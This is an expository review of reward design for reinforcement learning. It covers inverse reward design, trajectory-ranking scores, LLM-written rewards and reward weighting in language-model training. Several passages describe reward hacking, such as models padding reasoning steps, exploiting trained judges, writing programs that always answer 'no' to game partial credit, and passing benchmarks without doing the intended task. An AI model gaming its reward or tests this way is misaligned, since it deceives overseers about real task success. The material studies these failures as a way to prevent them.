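In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program choose new environments instead. After each reward, it looks for the environment where the designer's next answer should reduce its uncertainty most. This tends to be one where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. For example, a map where lava blocks the short route would help it decide between the two lava candidates, while another map of grass and dirt would not. The designer sees what behaviour the current reward produces in the chosen environment and revises the reward.

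They tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane around two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six components, and there were about 274,000 possible starting arrangements. To pick the next arrangement, the program compared 500 plausible rewards on 64 random arrangements, which took about four minutes.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own university then designed rewards for the driving they preferred, over four rounds. The new environments came from the program, a random draw, or a rule that picked the most crowded roads. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation in new environments, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the program's help led to the fewest violations.

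The program didn't always choose cases that looked hard. In one, the road was almost empty and the car still crashed. In others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle. This broke none of the seven rules, but the experts rated it as bad driving. The crowded roads were often repetitive, and earlier revisions had probably already dealt with them.

This is the most practical of the four methods, because the designer sees a failure and can fix it. It still can't find a problem that its simulator leaves out, so if no possible arrangement contains a pedestrian, the program will never show the designer a failure involving one.

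### Do designers get the training behaviour nearly right?

All four methods assume that designers are roughly right about the settings they consider. The Hungry-Thirsty study gives this some support. Most of the experts' rewards worked in the easiest layout, but just over half failed in at least one layout, as one would expect if people design for the cases they have seen. These results are a good reason not to take a written reward literally.

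The formula also assumes, though, that designers are less likely to write a reward the worse it is, and that one designer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. But many of the experts made the same mistake of ranking the agent's conditions without considering how rewards add up.

Shared mistakes are dangerous for any method that multiplies probabilities. Suppose a common error makes each written reward three times as likely under the wrong goal as under the right one. If both goals start out equally likely, the odds are 3 to 1 for the wrong goal after one reward and 243 to 1 after five. A robot that is cautious only when uncertain would then be almost certain of the wrong goal and have little reason for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name systematic errors as a limitation and leave them, along with studies of real designers, to future work.

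A better model of the designer might help a robot infer what the designer meant. If people choose weights by ranking conditions from best to worst, the robot could treat the weights as a ranking and disregard the behaviour they produce. This seems promising for Hungry-Thirsty, but someone would have to check how common this kind of ranking is in other tasks before using the approach there.

The Lunar Lander weights are a harder case, because six of the 11 participants mostly failed in the setting they were designing for. If the weights reward the lander for flying away from the pad, inverse reward design will infer that the designer wanted it to fly away. But these participants never saw a trained agent, so they had less chance to get the behaviour right than the method assumes.

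The robot's inference also depends on which behaviour it attributes to the designer. C1's agents never landed on the pad, although the best policy under C1's weights probably does. The robot would therefore infer roughly what C1 meant from the best policy, but not from the trained agents.

He and Dragan's approach copes better with shared mistakes than inference alone. An expert who rewarded the agent for not being thirsty would see the problem at once in a layout with the food far from the water. The program might propose such a layout because the expert's reward and a correct one lead to different behaviour there.

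Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that designers can be wrong about the world as well as about the weights. In their example, one button leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has them mixed up. No reward can both look right to this designer and make the robot press the safe button. They conclude that there may be no single true reward to recover, which would rule out inverse reward design in such cases.

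The conclusion holds for this example only because the reward is for pressing a button. If the designer could reward the safe state itself, one reward would work whichever button led there. Mechergui and Sreedharan's practical advice is still good. They want the robot to infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid, and to ask about them, since people can be right about those states while being wrong about how to get there.

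### Recent work and language models

Newer methods mostly keep the idea that a written goal is imperfect but drop the formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever models and people are both uncertain about it, rather than trying to recover the intended reward. The agent therefore gains less from pursuing uncertain rewards.

Other methods start from behaviour instead of written weights. In *GIFT* (2026), a language model infers a person's goal from demonstrations, then matches each new situation to a familiar one that is equivalent for that goal. A weighted sum learned in the familiar situations can then score the new one. *IR³* (2026) works backwards from a language model's behaviour to the reward that shaped it, to detect reward hacking.

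*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether language models can make this kind of inference themselves. The researchers gave models an incomplete list of a person's goals, the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting situation, and the plan the person expected a robot to follow. The models had to name all the goals, including the missing ones, and add no others. None of them asked a question unprompted. In a second round, the researchers told the models to ask questions, which another language model that knew the goals answered.

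| Problems solved | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stacking blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma, planning for rovers | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen, stacking blocks | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen, planning for rovers | 52% | 37% |

These are poor results, especially since the answers often listed the goals outright. Some answers also contained errors, and the models became more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. On the rover problems, the share of Qwen's answers with an invented goal rose from 5% to 34%. The experiment shows that asking helps only if the model makes good use of the answer. Gemma and Qwen had only 26 and 27 billion parameters, though, so larger models may well do better.

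There is also a theoretical argument for continuing to ask the designer what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, the reward is safe only if it contains a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. That minimum is a factor that grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the best chance the agent has, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome. If p is one in a million, the minimum is a million times the first factor. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward while the agent is in use and letting the agent query the designer.

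How much this matters for weighted sums depends on how far preferences generalise. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and a second version allows such inferences only within groups of similar outcomes. A weighted sum assumes nearly the opposite, that a few ratios between weights determine the value of every outcome. Human preferences are probably somewhere in between. Inverse reward design with a weighted sum can learn a lot from a few written rewards, but it will infer the wrong preferences with high confidence if the designer cares about something that none of the components measures.

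## Tools that score, search for or learn the weights

Inverse reward design interprets weights that a designer has already written. A designer can also check weights before training by testing whether the reward ranks example trajectories as a person would.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) turns this check into a number. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines it as a version of Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement between rankings that Booth and colleagues used. For each pair of trajectories that the person has compared, a program computes both returns and looks at which is higher. Then

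TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have the opposite order. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula simplifies to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

The driving example with returns of 10, 0 and −50 shows how this works. The person ranks four outcomes, one of which is a gamble that ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time:

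| Outcome | Average return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The reward gives the same order as the person for every pair except the gamble and staying parked, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

If the designer changes the crash return to −100, the gamble averages −1 and TAC rises to 1, a perfect score. But that score covers only the outcomes the person ranked. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve would still average about 0.8 points, more than a parked car.

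Ties matter mostly for sparse rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe trip and 0 for anything else. The gamble is then worth 0.9, and crashing ties with staying parked. Four pairs agree, one disagrees and one ties, which gives 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change TAC, because the order of the returns stays the same. Potential-based shaping doesn't change TAC either if both trajectories in each pair start from the same state, since it then adds the same amount to both returns. If they start from different states, the order can flip. For example, if one trajectory has a return of 10 and starts at a potential of 5, and another has a return of 8 and starts at a potential of 0, shaping changes their returns to 5 and 8.

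In the 2025 study that introduced TAC, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty grid. They had a ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips, and had to pick the reward that better matched it. Each person worked under three conditions:

| What they saw | Picked the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
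| The rewards, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without TAC, more than half of the participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, though three participants made no mistakes.

The set-up favoured the score, though, because the researchers counted the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry and used that count both to produce the "expert" ranking and to decide which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would match the count less closely. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward averaged 30 to 52 fed steps per episode, and agents trained on the other averaged fewer than two. Such large gaps make the 93% less impressive, but they also make the 65% look worse. People also seemed to choose faster with TAC, although the difference wasn't statistically significant and the timing didn't include ranking the trajectories.

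Ranking a few trajectories may be enough in a small task. The researchers scored 54 rewards for the grid with 12 trajectories and again with 1,200. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83, so ties aside, they put about 91% of pairs of rewards in the same order. With 25 trajectories, tau rose to 0.93. The trajectories came from agents at different stages of training, so they included bad, mediocre and good behaviour.

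TAC needed more data in a racing game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reward with the higher TAC would produce the better-liked driver. TAC predicted this clearly better than guessing only once it was calculated from about 100 comparisons.

A designer also can't use TAC to predict whether an agent will learn from a reward. In the 2026 Lunar Lander study, one reward with a TAC of 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 always did.

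### Fitting weights to comparisons

Once a person has compared enough trajectories, a computer can choose the weights itself. The standard method assumes that people usually prefer the trajectory with the higher return, and are more reliable when the gap is larger. If d is the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other, the probability of the person's choice is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

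This is the formula from the driving-style research, with only two options. The cross-entropy loss for a pair is −log P, which is small when the weights make the person's choice likely. The program averages the loss over all pairs and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it.

Muslimani and colleagues proposed a different loss in 2026, called Soft-TAC:

loss = 1 − tanh(αd)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α sets how steeply it rises from −1 to 1. As α grows, the loss for a pair approaches 0 if the weights rank it correctly and 2 if they don't, so the average loss approaches 1 − TAC. TAC itself can't guide small changes to the weights, because they usually leave every ranking the same.

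The two losses differ most on pairs that the current weights get badly wrong. In the table, α is 1, and "pull" is how fast the loss falls as d rises:

| d | Cross-entropy loss | Pull | Soft-TAC loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose someone clicks on the wrong video. As the program learns the right weights from the other pairs, d for the mislabelled pair becomes more negative. Under cross-entropy, this increases the pair's influence on the weights, while under Soft-TAC that influence gradually disappears.

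Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with five items worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times a single weight. Four comparisons correctly favour the larger item, and one wrongly favours item 2 over item 4. With Soft-TAC, the weight reached about 2.3 by the end of training. With cross-entropy, whose loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.53, it rose only a little because the wrong label counteracted the correct ones. But any positive weight ranks the five items correctly, so both methods found a perfect reward. The example shows that a wrong label has less effect under Soft-TAC. It doesn't show that this leads to better behaviour.

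If the program starts with bad weights, however, the pairs that look hopeless may be the ones the person got right, and Soft-TAC will barely learn from them.

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that wrong labels don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. They assume that some available reward fits all the correct labels, and the result holds as α goes to infinity. Their experiments used an α of 1, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

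### How well fitted rewards work

For Lunar Lander, the researchers compared the two losses by using each one ten times to fit weights to the expert's 148 choices. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC weights landed on the pad in 70% of test runs, compared with 50% for cross-entropy and 100% for the default weights. With so few fits, the difference between the two losses could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

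They also trained neural networks as rewards for two simulated robots, using thousands of comparisons per person that they derived from ratings:

| Robot | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |

Higher is better in both rows. Changing the loss made much less difference than switching from the reward that came with the task to either fitted reward.

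Soft-TAC did better in Gran Turismo 7. Besides the aggressive and timid styles, the researchers fitted a fast one. They fitted only one or two weights per style and kept the rest of the game's usual reward fixed:

| Style | Fitted component | Usual weight | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress along the track | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
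| Timid | Penalty for collisions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

For the fast style, the Soft-TAC drivers averaged 271 seconds per lap over 552 cars, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the usual reward. They also left fewer laps unfinished. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs automatically by lap time, so the pairs that worsened cross-entropy's results can't have been human mistakes. The reward model couldn't rank those pairs correctly.

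The aggressive Soft-TAC drivers left the track more often than the aggressive cross-entropy drivers, but didn't finish in a significantly better place. The timid Soft-TAC drivers had fewer collisions than drivers trained on the usual reward and finished further back. They were more timid than the cross-entropy drivers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In the five-item example, the same comparisons gave a weight of 0.53 or 2.3 depending on the loss. The difference didn't matter with only one weight, but when the other weights are fixed, a larger fitted weight changes the trade-offs. The Soft-TAC weights in Gran Turismo may therefore depend on the method as well as the preferences. For the fast style, the researchers got the result they wanted.

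### Searching for weights automatically

If a designer has a task metric, a computer can run the trial-and-error loop without anyone comparing trajectories. Singh and colleagues did this by trying every reward on a list. Later researchers used evolutionary search over small reward programs. AutoRL (2019) tuned the weights of reward components that people had chosen.

Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials than an exhaustive search. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes using it to train a spacecraft to dock. The program first trains with a few randomly chosen settings and measures the results. It then builds a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how well untried settings would work, and uses it to choose which settings to try next. Each trial is still a full training run of several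 thousand episodes. The researchers used the best settings in longer runs, where they gradually added constraints and increased the starting distance.

A search of this kind finds weights that suit one learning algorithm with particular settings. Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, trained a simulated car to park and found that the best reward parameters depended strongly on the algorithm's settings. They had to search over both together to get stable training. Dierkes and colleagues found the same dependence for their humanoid, and a weaker one for simpler tasks. Someone who copies the weights from such a search without the settings may get much worse results.

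### Language models that write the reward

A search over weights can't add a component that the designer forgot. A language model can, because it writes the whole reward as code.

The best-known early system was Eureka (2023). *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) explains how it works. A language model reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one and keeps the reward function whose agent scores best on a success measure defined by a person. It then gives the model statistics on how each component of the reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch. Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on most of its test tasks.

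Those statistics don't show what the agent looked like. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that also watches videos of the behaviour. It works as follows:

1. A person writes an instruction, such as to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The model (GPT-5) also gets the simulator's code, including the condition for success, and splits the task into about five to ten subtasks.
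2. The model writes four or eight rewards. Each is a weighted sum of components scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a large bonus for success.
3. The system trains an agent on each reward and records several runs.
4. The model watches each run and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason.
5. The system keeps the reward with the best average score. The model may reword one subtask, then revises the reward to fix the failures it saw.
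6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the system has completed five rounds.

In one round of the package task, the robot pushed the box with its torso. The model scored "place both hands on the box" at 0.5 and found that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing without hands earned nothing, whereas a person might have raised the weight on touching. Over the five rounds, a separate score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the box was already reaching the target every time by the second round.

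The weights look like a person's first guess. For a robot arm that has to plug in a charger, the model's first reward gave 1 for approaching the charger, 1.5 for grasping it, 2 for bringing it near the socket and 8 for success, along with four smaller weights. The agent can earn up to 6.8 points per step without succeeding, and it earns them for being in a good position rather than for improving it. If success ended the run, an arm that held the charger just outside the socket for three steps would earn more than one that plugged it in at once.

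On 12 tabletop tasks, the system did better than both kinds of human-written reward:

| Reward | Success | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 17% | 0.28 |
| Expert-written dense reward | 74% | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 |

On four harder tasks with a humanoid robot, it succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka, compared with 8% for human-designed rewards. It scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, which threw the package to the target.

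The gap between sparse and dense rewards is large and unsurprising. The comparison with experts is less fair, because the system could try 20 rewards per tabletop task and keep the best, while the experts had one fixed reward. On two of the tasks, raising the number of rewards per round from one to eight increased success from 20% to 100%. Cardenoso and Caarls likewise found that the average reward function from a language model fails, and that good ones appear only over several runs.

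The instruction scores should also be treated with caution. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave them after watching videos, and the system had used a similar judge to select its rewards, so it may have learned to produce behavior that such judges score highly. But when Lee and colleagues added video-watching to a version of Eureka, success on two tasks also rose, from 55% to 83%.

### Who decides which reward is best

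*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides a more independent test. It compared the Reward Design Agent with five other systems under equal training budgets. The agent was the only one of the six without access to the benchmark's own score during the search, and its results were less consistent on tasks with humanoids and with robots that care for patients. The paper also tested 30 design choices, many of them the researchers' own, and only four clearly helped. One of the four was ranking rewards by actual task success.

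The researchers suspect that some outcomes are too hard to see in a video. Two of them rated videos for whether the robot had done its task, and their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid tasks. A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, so a model that judges videos should at least get the force readings too.

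A benchmark's score can also be wrong. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The study was small, but the handwritten policies are enough to show that a policy can score well without walking.

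Some systems try to work without a success measure supplied by a person. Cardenoso and Caarls had a language model write its own measures from a written description of the task, and got results comparable to Eureka's or better. Someone still has to write the description, and if it omits something important, the measures may omit it too.

Ma and colleagues tested what a person's comments add. They asked for a driver that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A language model wrote the rewards, a model that could see the races chose the best driver in each of four rounds, and one of the researchers commented on it. The researchers ran the whole process ten times for each version:

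| Version | Drivers that met the limits on collisions and leaving the track | Drivers that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GT Sophy is a superhuman driver, and experts had refined its reward over a long time, so three wins are a strong result. Without a person's comments, though, most of the drivers broke the limits. The model agreed with people's choices between two drivers 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79% of the time, so unusual preferences probably weren't the problem. Choosing the better of two bad drivers doesn't identify the faults they share.

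The model wasn't especially good at setting weights either. When Ma and colleagues re-tuned the weights of its rewards to match its best one, the rewards became almost identical, with an average correlation near 1. The rewards had used much the same components and differed mostly in their weights. The researchers suggest that better weight tuning could make good drivers more common, and leave it as an open problem.

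All of these searches choose rewards by training agents on them, so they can overfit the rewards to the learning algorithm, just as people do. They also try far more rewards than a person would.

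## Dense, sparse and weighted rewards in training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to decide how finely to score and how to weight the parts of the score. The model is the agent, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is a trajectory. Suppose a model writes a program that passes nine of ten tests. There are three common ways to reward it:

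| Reward | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the program passes every test | 0 |
| Partial credit | The share of tests it passes | 0.9 |
| Step by step | The quality of each stage of the reasoning | One score per stage |

Researchers call both partial credit for tests and step-by-step scores dense. Partial credit is more finely graded than a final-answer reward, but it also arrives only once, at the end. Only step-by-step scores can indicate where in a long answer the model went wrong.

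### Why developers moved to checkable answers

Step-by-step scores usually come from a second model trained to rate reasoning, and it matters how the developer combines them. If the reward is their sum, a six-step solution that scores 0.9 on each step gets 5.4, while a rambling twenty-step solution that scores 0.5 on each gets 10. The model can then raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps, much as the agent in the grid could by walking back and forth. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, the two solutions get 0.9 and 0.5, so the better one gets the higher reward.

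In its January 2025 report on the model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed step-by-step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and that a model can learn to exploit a trained judge. For R1's reasoning training, DeepSeek used rules instead. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code against tests, and a separate reward covered the format of the response.

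Cost is another reason. Zhu and colleagues point out that automatic checks let developers scale up supervision wherever a program can verify the outcome. But many useful answers, such as advice or essays, can't be checked this way. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes using both rules and a model to score answers. For reasoning and agent tasks, rules score the outcome, alongside a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a model grades each answer against criteria written for that question.

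An automatically checked reward can give partial credit, since a program can count the tests passed as easily as it can check whether all of them passed. Developers who want automatic checks therefore still have to choose between partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Partial credit helps a model that rarely succeeds, but it can also reward a shortcut. Suppose the task is to write a program that checks whether a number is prime, and eight of the ten tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always answers "no" gets 0.8. If the model makes a real attempt each time, and half its programs pass every test while the other half crash, it averages 0.5. Partial credit therefore pushes the model towards writing programs that always answer "no". With an all-or-nothing reward, the shortcut gets 0 and the real attempts still average 0.5. A fully correct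 program scores highest under both rewards, but the model may never learn to write one reliably if it settles on the shortcut first.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards with and without partial credit in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*. They removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents, shuffled them and trained models to put them back in order. The original document supplies the correct order, so nobody has to write an answer key. If the correct order is B, A, D, C and the model answers B, A, C, D, it gets 0.5 with partial credit and 0 without. An answer that omits or repeats a paragraph gets 0 either way.

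A random order of eight paragraphs is completely right once in 40,320 tries, but it puts at least one paragraph in the right place about 63% of the time. Training began with two paragraphs, where a random order is right half the time, and gradually increased the number to eight.

The researchers then tested the models on RULER, a benchmark of other tasks that involve long texts. The two rewards led to similar scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the all-or-nothing reward did clearly worse for Qwen2.5-7B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare successes made Qwen's training unstable. This would fit the video-puzzle experiment, where partial credit helped only on the puzzle that the model had rarely solved before. Testing the explanation would require comparing how often each model got the order right at the start.

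Partial credit might also delay reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a slight delay in a coding task when the model got partial credit for the tests it passed, but the delay wasn't statistically significant.

These comparisons don't support a general rule, so the starting success rate is still the most useful guide.

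### Correctness, length and format

Developers often want answers that are correct, short and in a particular format, so they add up a weighted reward for each. What the model learns depends on the weights and on how the training algorithm processes the total.

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It computes an advantage for each answer:

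advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The division puts the advantages for every question on the same scale, whatever the size of its rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this does to a sum of rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short:

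| First answer | Second answer | Add up, then normalise | Normalise each reward, then add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing | Short | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Earns nothing | Short and correct | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GRPO uses the method in the third column, so it encourages a short wrong answer as strongly as a short correct one. The fourth column shows Liu and colleagues' alternative, which normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. This encourages the short correct answer twice as strongly as the short wrong one.

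Adding up the rewards first also hides which ones an answer earned. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that the training signal then depends only on the weighted totals, so different mixtures of rewards with the same totals have the same effect. This is how a weighted sum is supposed to work. If a developer has decided that one point for brevity is worth one point for correctness, two answers with one point each should count equally. The more serious problem is the first one, that an answer with two points gets no more encouragement than an answer with one.

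Separate normalisation doesn't always recover the mixture either. Liu and colleagues say it would give non-zero advantages to two correct but long answers and a third that is short but wrong. But with equal weights, all three advantages are zero, because each answer's normalised length score is the negative of its normalised correctness score.

### Weights that stop being exchange rates

A better argument for normalising rewards separately is that a reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum, whatever weights the developer intended. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, makes this point. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, where the model had to call software tools, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so with equal weights correctness could move the total six times as far. Separate normalisation removes this difference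 in scale.

It also means that the weights no longer set a fixed exchange rate. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question. Eight are correct, and all but one are short. The long answer happens to be correct. Being long is so unusual in this group that normalisation magnifies it:

| Answer | Total before normalising | Correctness advantage | Length advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | +0.97 | −3.75 | −2.78 |
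| Wrong but short | 1 | −0.97 | +0.25 | −0.72 |

The two answers tie under the original rewards, but separate normalisation discourages the correct one much more. Even if the developer doubles the weight on correctness, the wrong answer still scores slightly higher (−1.69 against −1.81). In a group with eight short answers and eight long ones, the same doubled weight would favour the correct answer. So the trade-off between correctness and brevity changes from question to question and during training.

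In practice, separate normalisation did well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, five times with each method on the tool-calling task:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Add up, then normalise | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add up, subtract the average, don't divide | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise each reward, then add up | 32.8% | 80.7% |

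The third method keeps the difference between one point and two, and Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses it. In this experiment, the model trained with it never learned the format, but a result from one small model on one task doesn't show that the method is generally bad.

### When halving a weight does almost nothing

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and a smaller model trained with the same rewards reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell.

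The researchers tried the obvious remedy of giving length a smaller weight. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

Normalisation can make a weight irrelevant. If all the answers to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only by length. With a length weight of w, every short answer gets w points and every long one gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1. The same happens when all the answers are correct. This effect may not explain much of Liu and colleagues' result, because they used a sampling method designed to skip such questions. They attribute the result to the difference in difficulty between the two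 rewards.

Changing the rule worked better than changing the weight. In a second version, the model got the length point only if its answer was also correct:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct on AIME | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add up, then normalise | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalise separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Add up, then normalise; length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
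| Normalise separately; length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the new rule, short wrong answers earn nothing, so the model can't get the easier reward for brevity first. Only the last version beat the original model's accuracy. Changing the length weight also had a more predictable effect under this rule. The language model in Lee and colleagues' study used a similar condition for pushing a box.

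### Who sets the weights in a rubric

For answers that a program can't check, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Another language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up their weights. The reward is again a weighted sum, but it can have dozens of components, which usually differ from question to question.

Sometimes experts set the weights. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write questions and rubrics to test language models on law and finance. For each criterion, the writer chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole number within that level. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7 and slightly important ones 1 to 3, with matching negative ranges for faults.

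Choosing a level first should make the numbers more consistent, but the scale itself settles some of the trade-offs. Three optional extras at 3 points each outweigh an essential criterion at 8. Two experts who agree that something is slightly important can still give it weights that differ threefold. (Decision analysts found the same kind of dependence on the numbers a method offers.)

Other experts set no weights. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians wrote criteria for 2,500 medical cases, about 30 per case, and every criterion counts equally. *ClinConsensus* acknowledges that equal weighting doesn't reflect how much more serious some clinical errors are than others, and leaves weights to future work.

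Language models can also assign the weights, and some developers then correct those weights. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, warns that a teacher model's weights can overemphasise secondary behaviours. It therefore keeps the criteria but refits the weights so that the rubric's ranking of runs matches their outcomes.

*MetaRubric* (2026) changes the weights during training. It starts with four classes of criteria, from "nice-to-have" to things an answer must not do, and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model keeps failing. Partway through training, the weights therefore reflect both how much the criteria matter and how often the model fails them. This is another reason to follow Booth and colleagues' advice and keep a separate, fixed statement of the goal.

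### How far experts agree

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much experts agree on the weights of a rubric used to train a language model, and the closest figures measure something else.

In *PRBench*, a second expert agreed that a criterion was justified 93.9% of the time. These experts judged whether the criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on how many points it should be worth.

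*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians, and at most five, judged whether a given answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. Most of the variation was specific to the case. The physicians gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the data don't cover weights. But verdicts matter as much as weights, because changing a verdict changes the answer's score by the criterion's full weight.

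The most direct evidence on weights comes from a study of how student theses are graded. For *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026), Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each of five chapters, 35 criteria in all. The supervisors' average weights differed from the defaults of an automated grading system by 4.3 percentage points on average and by up to 16. The system's designers put much more weight than the supervisors did on how well an introduction positions the thesis within its field. The paper compares only averages, so it doesn't show how much the supervisors differed from one another, but this could be calculated from the survey data the researchers released.

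### How much rubric weights matter

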